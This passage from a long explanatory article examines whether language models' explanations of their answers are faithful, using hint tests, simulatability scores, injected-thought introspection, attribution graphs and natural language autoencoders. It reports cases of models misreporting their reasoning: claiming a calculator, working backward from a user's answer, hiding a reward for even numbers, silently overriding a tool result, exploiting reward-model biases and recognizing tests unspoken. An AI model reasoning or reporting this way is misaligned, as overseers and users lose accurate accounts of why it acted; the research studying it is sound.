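Simple programs check whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a close variant. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced the forerunner of Phi-CCT, acknowledges that this check misses synonyms. The check also counts an explanation that contains the right word but makes no sense.

Judge models can recognize a paraphrased acknowledgment of a hint, but they differ in what they count as one. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the 10,276 cases from his hint experiment. A search for set phrases found that 74.4 percent acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three judge models for the cases without a match raised this to 82.6 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every case, the figure was 69.7 percent.

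The two methods disagreed most about the professor's opinion, where the search with the panel counted 97.3 percent of cases as acknowledged and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9 percent. The search accepted any phrase such as "the professor suggested", while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the suggestion. Many chains of thought probably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve by one method and seventh by the other.

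This may explain part of the dispute over DeepSeek-R1. The Redwood Research project also found R1 much more open about what changed its answers than Chen and colleagues had. But when an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, read the same transcripts, the result was close to that of Chen and colleagues. Nobody has correct labels to check which judge is right.

For feedback, the stricter standard seems more useful. Suppose a teacher mentions expecting a 6, and the model writes, "You suggested a 6, and the report has only one round of measurements." This explanation mentions the suggestion, but the teacher still can't tell whether the model would have given a 7 without the suggestion.

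### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning useless?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A short text has to leave out most of what happened in the model. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. They are right that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still report other real reasons. But a hint test counts only cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one. Except when the switch happened by chance, the answer would have been different without the hint, so leaving it out is a serious omission for a student who wants to know why the mark was a 6.

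The omission of a hint can be hard to spot because the rest of the reasoning may be sound. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint influences small choices in the reasoning. A model that has read the hint "about a 6" might treat a single round of measurements as a serious fault when it would otherwise have called it minor, and every sentence in its comment could still be defensible.

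METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a more optimistic reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It argues that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its reasoning to mention the hint. METR gave models math problems that they couldn't solve without help, along with clues that took some work to use. One clue was an email containing a brainteaser and a note that adding 4 to its solution would give the answer. If a model got the problem right, it must have used the clue.

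METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, only three plausibly failed to meet this standard. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue. METR also had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3 percent of the runs in which the solver had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. It did about as well on easy clues.

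These results support reading a model's chain of thought when one is available, especially for complicated tasks. They are less reassuring about grading. When a model correctly answers a very hard problem without a proper solution, readers can easily see that something is missing. But a mark of 6 needs no long derivation, so the comment explaining it can look complete even if the teacher's remark or the report's length decided the mark. Most of the influences a school would worry about are also simple enough for a model to follow without writing anything down.

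Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers should also ask whether an explanation is *actionable*, meaning that it helps someone make a better decision. They propose treating a model's explanation as an argument that people assess before making the decision themselves. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because no one can safely act on an explanation that misreports the model's reasons. How much faithfulness matters depends on the action. A student who reads "You measured each tray only once" can confirm it and run a better experiment next time, even if length decided the mark. But to appeal the mark, the student needs to know what decided it.

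## Does an explanation help predict what the model will do next?

Suppose the model tells the student, "You measured each tray only once, so I gave 6 out of 10 for method." If that was the reason, a version of the report with three rounds of measurements should get a higher mark, and a version with only the spelling corrected should get another 6. If the marks repeatedly differ from such predictions, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

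*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction as a general test of faithfulness. Someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers in similar cases. This test measures how much an observer learns from the explanation as a whole, whereas hint and insertion tests check whether it mentions one particular influence.

### Earlier prediction tests

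Researchers call a model *simulatable* if people can predict its answers to new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of computer-generated explanation helped people make such predictions. They found clear evidence of help in very few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

Explanations in words can also give the answer away. Anyone who reads "so I gave 6" can predict the 6 without learning how the model decides on marks. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, adjusted their scores for such leaks. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, instead had observers use an explanation to predict the model's answers to different questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer should predict that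 it will also say penguins can fly.

In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. This explanation is sensible, and it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that observers who read a model's explanations correctly predicted its answers to yes-or-no questions about 80 percent of the time, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions. But it is hard to say whether 80 percent is good, because they did not measure how well observers predicted without the explanations.

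### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues measured both. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave the company soon. The questions came from seven datasets, one of which consists of moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups.

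For each case, they found another real case that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. For the dilemmas, they paired cases that differed only in who was involved. This gave them 1,000 pairs from each collection, or 7,000 in all.

The model under test answers the first case and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, reads both cases and the first answer, and guesses how the tested model will answer the second case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues used five predictors and averaged their accuracy. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is

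$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80 to 86 percent. Accuracy was 20 points short of perfect and the explanations closed 6 of them, so the NSG is 6/20, or 30 percent. The NSG would be 100 percent if the explanations made every prediction correct, and negative if they made predictions worse.

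On average, each of the 18 models' explanations helped predict its behavior. NSG ranged from 11.0 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about GPT-5.2 from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, an NSG of 34.7 percent. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

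For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues also compared the explanations written for users with the models' chains of thought. The explanations helped predictors more, although they averaged only 135 words, compared with 722 for the chains of thought. Predictors may have had trouble finding the important reasons in the longer text.

Some of the gain came from predictors wrongly expecting a change less often. When the tested model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with it. The two most accurate predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Their accuracies imply an NSG of about 23 percent for the stronger two and 33 to 36 percent for the others. A capable observer may therefore learn less from an explanation than the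 headline figures suggest, though the comparison is rough because the stronger two made far fewer predictions.

### Explanations that mislead

How much explanations helped also depended on the subject. Average NSG was 42.8 percent for diabetes and only 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, continuing straight was still the choice consistent with that principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died both times, which fits a preference for sparing women better than the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

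Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The rate was 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. These figures probably overstate how often the explanation caused the wrong guesses, because they include cases in which the predictors would have guessed wrong without it.

Some predictions also fail because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent. The actual NSG was 35.6 percent, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

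When models predicted people's income, their explanations were more often highly misleading if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. The explanations therefore did not generally seem to conceal prejudice. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they weigh the most relevant facts.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

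Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The table compares the results for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
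|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models disagreed about a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly guessed the model's prediction for the second employee when they had that model's own explanation, and guessed wrong when they had the other model's.

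Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their inputs and outputs. Part of the advantage could come from a model reading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models also had an advantage without writing one.

The advantage is consistent but small. Another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no information about how the tested model reached its answer. Most of the NSG therefore reflects reasons that any well-informed model might give. A teacher could get similar help by asking a different model why a report might deserve a 6.

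Even the remaining tenth doesn't require a model to examine its own workings, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. A model that relies heavily on an employee's time at the company when it answers may also tend to mention it when it explains.

Other tests of privileged access have produced conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another experiment, models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's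 behavior as well as the other model did.

### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

These comparisons are indirect because researchers don't know what was happening inside the model when it answered. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by inserting a known concept into the model. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while it answered a different question. This is a form of steering, which means changing activations on purpose to see how the output changes.

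Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the injected word about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. The injections also did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

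The model still failed most of the time. After an injection of "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also warns that when a model succeeds, the experiment confirms only that the model noticed something and named it correctly. The model may have made up the rest of its account, such as how the thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains a past answer. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude then called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This fits Afendulev and colleagues' finding that models use information stored while answering. It also shows that this information can lead a model to claim an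 intention it never had.

Later studies suggest that noticing an injection and identifying it are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two very large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported a thought in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies when the injection was at the most favorable layer, but it named the right word in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Of the wrong words it named, 74.8 percent were "apple". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a wider gap for a small model that also processes images. That model detected 61 percent of injections but named the concept in only 3.3 percent of trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the two abilities to largely separate mechanisms in a third model.

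In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models that report an injected thought have detected the injection itself. They used prompts such as "You are obsessed with X" to push models toward a concept without injecting anything into the activations. Two open models that could detect real injections often reported an injected thought after these prompts too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

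A general ability to detect that something is unusual would not help much with explaining a mark, because the cause can be something ordinary, such as a lab report being short. A model could be good at detecting injected patterns, which are artificial disturbances, and still fail to identify that length had lowered the mark.

### Right predictions from the wrong reason

An explanation can predict behavior without giving its cause. Suppose length alone decides the method mark, but the model's explanation attributes a low mark to taking only one round of measurements. A teacher tests this explanation on 100 reports by students who repeated their measurements, predicting a higher mark for each. Describing the repeats takes space, so 80 of these reports are longer than the original, and the teacher is right about those 80. Only the other 20, which are no longer than the original, show that the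 explanation is wrong.

Mayne and colleagues' pairs have a milder version of this problem. If two patients differ in both age and blood pressure and the model's answer changes, an explanation that cites either feature can lead to the right prediction. Mayne and colleagues allowed two differences because models may weigh features in combination, and a test that changes one feature at a time would miss this.

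A true explanation can also score low because the observer didn't need it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow the rules it stated, which made its behavior easier to predict even without the rules and so lowered its NSG. The same might happen with a grading model that followed the rubric exactly. A teacher who knew the rubric could predict the model's marks, so even faithful explanations would add almost nothing.

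A low score can also come from the predictor rather than the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave predictor models a classification task with no explanations and no examples of the tested model's answers. On several datasets, the predictors still matched its answers more than 70 percent of the time, apparently by solving the task themselves. Adding explanations changed their guesses only slightly. Mayne and colleagues' formula subtracts how well a predictor does without the explanation, but a good explanation will still score low if the predictor ignores it. People may use explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with both human users and judge models, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

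### From yes-or-no answers to feedback

Mayne and colleagues' main results come from tasks with two possible answers, mostly based on a short list of facts. Karvonen and colleagues studied prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They looked for unexpected behavior, edited the prompt, and had the model answer repeatedly to see what changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed two items in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

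They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own behavior of this kind and gave the explanations to five predictors, which judged whether particular edits would change the behavior. The explanations did not improve the predictions. Training the models to give better explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

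Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. They had looked for odd behavior and mistakes, which are probably harder to explain than ordinary answers. But a teacher most needs a faithful explanation when the model has made a mistake, such as overlooking the control tray.

In one of their examples, a model had to pick two of 14 television shows and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. A teacher who asks a model to choose the best reports in a class could likewise get plausible reasons for a choice that depended on the order of the files.

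Written feedback is harder to test because it has no fixed set of possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) proposes having an observer infer what information the next output should contain, then checking whether it appears. If a model says it looks at controls first, an observer could predict that its comment on the next report will discuss them. But the comment "Your report has no control group" would fulfill that prediction even if the report described one. Mayne and colleagues consider extending NSG to free text an open problem. Marks are easier to predict than comments, so a school could use this kind of test on the reasons for its marks before that problem is solved.

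## What can be confirmed by examining the model's internal activity?

Editing a report or predicting a mark shows how a model's output depends on its input, but different causes can produce the same pattern of marks. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look at what happens between input and output, which sometimes lets them confirm or refute a stated reason. They use four main kinds of tool.

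| Tool | What researchers can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether activations contain information about a property | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Whether changing certain activations changes the output | Whether the model works the same way without interference |
| Attribution graph | A likely chain of steps from prompt to answer | Which steps the graph misses |
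| Text generated from activations | A readable guess at what the activations represent | Whether each detail is true |

### Information the model may not use

To build a probe for control groups, a researcher would run many lab reports through the model, some with a control group and some without, and record the activations *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h<sub>d</sub>* at one layer. A simple formula turns them into a probability:

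$$P(\text{control group}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the known labels. If the probe also does well on new reports, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of report. But if reports with a control group tend to have longer method sections, the probe may have learned to detect length instead.

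A probe can accurately detect something that the model doesn't use. Suppose one number inside a grading model, *c*, is 1 if the report has a control group and 0 if it doesn't. Another number, *l*, runs from 0 for the shortest reports to 1 for the longest. The model calculates the method mark as 5 + 3*l*, so the cress report, with an *l* of 1/3, gets a 6. A probe could read *c* correctly every time, but changing *c* would never change a mark. A school would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probe that the model takes control groups into account.

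In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known biases. They looked at *features*, patterns in the activations that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and found one that represented the reward models' biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. The feature's activity in a conversation therefore doesn't show whether it influenced a particular reply.

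The researchers examined how the bias features affected the model's output. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and other features active in ordinary recipes contributed more. The bias features mattered much more when the model added an unrequested rhyme about its own poem. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to about 12 percent.

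### Changing the activations

Researchers commonly intervene in two ways. Steering adds or subtracts a pattern, as Lindsey did with the word "dust". Patching replaces activations from one run of the model with activations from a run on different text. Afendulev and colleagues used patching to show that models' statements about their sources depend on information the models stored while answering.

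Lindsey and colleagues tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so it does use the state as an intermediate step.

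It also has a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Disabling either route may change nothing even though the model was using it, as with repeated passages in a prompt.

An intervention can also miss a mechanism if it is applied at the wrong place in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Steering the model toward "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. If they had steered only at other words, they might have concluded that the model wasn't planning its rhyme.

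Interventions can also put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of a place that isn't a US state, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. Results that require stronger interventions show less about how the model normally works.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

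An *attribution graph* maps how features influence one another, and ultimately the output, as a model responds to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers make one. Superposition makes a model's individual numbers hard to interpret, so the researchers train a substitute for part of each layer. The substitute approximates the original but uses features that are easier to label. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it, and they remove weak connections to make the graph readable.

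Because the graph describes this partly substituted model, Lindsey and colleagues draw hypotheses from it and test them by intervening in the original model. They used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two sets of steps running in parallel.

One set of features estimates the size of the answer to 36 + 59. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other set finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

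The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method children learn in school. The researchers also made a graph for the longer conversation that included this question and found that the same features had produced the 95.

The arithmetic in Claude's explanation is correct, but the explanation only partly describes what the model did. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5, but the graph shows no carrying and includes an estimate that the explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do addition through a separate process. A grading model could have the same problem if it learned how to justify marks from teachers' comments but learned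 to choose marks in some other way.

The evidence for the steps in the graph is stronger than the evidence that carrying is absent, since the substitute might have missed a step. The researchers confirmed one of the steps in a different setting. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when Claude writes the year in one journal citation. The citation is to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude wrote 1998 instead.

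### Explanations that match the steps, and ones that don't

Attribution graphs can also support an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

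This is good evidence that preeclampsia was a real reason for the question. A list of active features would not have been enough, because features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses this case and points out that finding out how the model reached its answer requires knowing which features activate which. The graph also showed that the pregnancy had the most influence on the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. An explanation that gave all the symptoms equal importance would have been medically reasonable but less faithful to the model.

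The researchers also compared chains of thought about math. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did work out the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

In the third example, the problem was to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have gotten 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that Claude had worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggested answer changed the reasoning to match.

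Even in this case, the researchers could not explain why the model had used the user's answer at all. Their method doesn't explain how attention heads move information between words, so it can't trace why a model attended to a hint. The researchers also knew what kind of fault to look for, which someone auditing a real comment might not.

The method is also slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work. A prompt containing a lab report and its rubric could easily run to a thousand words.

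### Turning activations into sentences

A faster approach is to translate activations into words. One group of tools, called *lenses*, usually produces a list of likely words for each activation. The blogger mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, rightly cautions that a lens's output is "maybe causally relevant". The *Jacobian lens* bases its translation on how small changes at one layer affect what the model later writes, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate translation for each group, and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. The new version was better at picking up intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

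A list of words can still be ambiguous. If a lens produces "control", "tray" and "missing" for the cress report, the model may have treated the control tray as missing, or it may have treated the tray as present and something else as missing. A full sentence could distinguish between these two readings.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which describe activations in whole paragraphs. Nobody has a correct description of an activation to train on, so the researchers used two models, both of which began as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers first trained both models on summaries written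 by another Claude model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation accurately.

The score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average of all activations, then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

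The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared distance of 0.5, and rebuilding activations from descriptions reduces it to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of their experiments resembles the hint tests. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward for even numbers did appear in the NLA's descriptions.

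To check that this information affected the answer, the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized. They had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then steered Claude with the difference between the two. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with random changes. An NLA could therefore help find an influence that a model's explanation omits, and steering could help confirm it.

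Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. An AI agent had to find the single motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without seeing the training data that had caused them. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other tools for examining activations.

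### Does a good reconstruction mean that the description is true?

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. A description of the carrot rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a particular collection that the passage never mentioned. As training continued, reconstruction improved, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same.

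A false detail can remain in explanations after training because it may help with reconstruction, or at least do little harm. For example, an explanation that names the wrong Korean source still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But the results varied too much for this test to reliably show whether any one claim is true.

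The claim that matters most to a reader may have little effect on the score. Suppose an NLA describes an activation from the cress report as "a student's biology report about growing plants, with no control group". The first part might be enough to rebuild most of the activation, so the description could score well even if the model had not treated the control group as missing.

A verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the style or order of the words carries information that a human reader can't see. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This makes the descriptions useful to read, although they may still be false.

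Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one such claim, that Claude had recognized a test without saying so. Descriptions suggested this on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding test but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. They also suggested it less often when the researchers made test scenarios more realistic. This pattern supports the descriptions as a group, but in a single description it is hard to separate signs that Claude recognized a test from references to the task's format.

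The researchers therefore give more weight to general themes than to details, and more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring words. They also try to confirm important findings by other methods. Neuronpedia offers NLAs for two open models online. In its post *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn users about invented content and ask researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game.

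Compute is another limit, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 1,000-token lab report would produce 300,000 tokens, about the length of two or three novels.

### Did the answer come from the supplied text?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that it sometimes ignored the results of tools it had used. In one case, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude had been instructed to report results accurately, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so its answer was correct but did not faithfully report the tool's result.

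Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA, whose descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 while reading the question and later reused that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, before it called the tool. When Claude wrote the final answer, it drew on both its own number and the tool's result, but more strongly on its own.

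This kind of evidence can reveal more than a citation or a correct quotation because it concerns where the model got its answer. A similar investigation could show whether a tutor took an unusual definition from the textbook or replaced it with a familiar one from memory. But the researchers knew both numbers in advance and examined a single answer closely. When the textbook and the model's memory agree, an investigator can't use a difference between them to trace the answer. Probes can sort large numbers of answers by origin, as *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* did, but they can't show that the model used the information they detect.

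Researchers have also found internal activity that helps explain why a model sometimes invents an answer when it has no source. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer the question" are active by default. When a question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers. When asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin, the model says that it doesn't know. When researchers activated the "known answer" features for that question, the model usually said that Batkin plays chess.

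Anthropic says that the same thing can happen without interference when a model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognizing the name suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes something up. A monitor might detect this pattern and warn a student who asks about a little-known scientist. It would be less useful for checking a comment such as "Your report has no control group", because a mistake there could come from misreading the report.

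### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

After comparing their three chains of thought, Lindsey and colleagues proposed looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across many prompts, so that a program could detect it automatically. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. Their method, VERITAS, starts with pairs of chains of thought about the same question, one labeled faithful and the other unfaithful. Pairing them by question helps separate differences in faithfulness from differences in subject.

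VERITAS divides each chain of thought into stages and compares the activations of faithful and unfaithful versions at each stage and layer. It then uses the Jacobian lens to find words that fit the differences. In one set of tests, faithful reasoning stayed closer to words about the context of the question, and words about checking became more prominent toward the end. Unfaithful reasoning moved away from the context early, and words about explaining and reporting dominated. A simple classifier judges new chains of thought by how strongly these words are present and how this changes over the course of the reasoning.

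VERITAS averaged 74.9 percent balanced accuracy across five datasets for a Qwen model and 73.7 percent for a Llama model. The best competing methods reached 65.5 and 64.4 percent. A judge model that read only the Qwen model's written reasoning averaged 57.5 percent, not much better than guessing. Activations therefore seem to contain evidence that the judge could not find in the text.

The detector would still make many mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 grading explanations are unfaithful, and the detector correctly classifies 75 percent of each kind. It would catch 15 of the unfaithful explanations but wrongly flag 20 of the 80 faithful ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Its accuracy also depends on the questions. A version of VERITAS with fewer measurements scored 83.1 percent on one dataset for the Qwen model but only 60.3 percent on a set of difficult biology questions. A school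 would need labeled examples of grading explanations to know how accurate the detector would be for its own grading.

### How far developers rely on these tools

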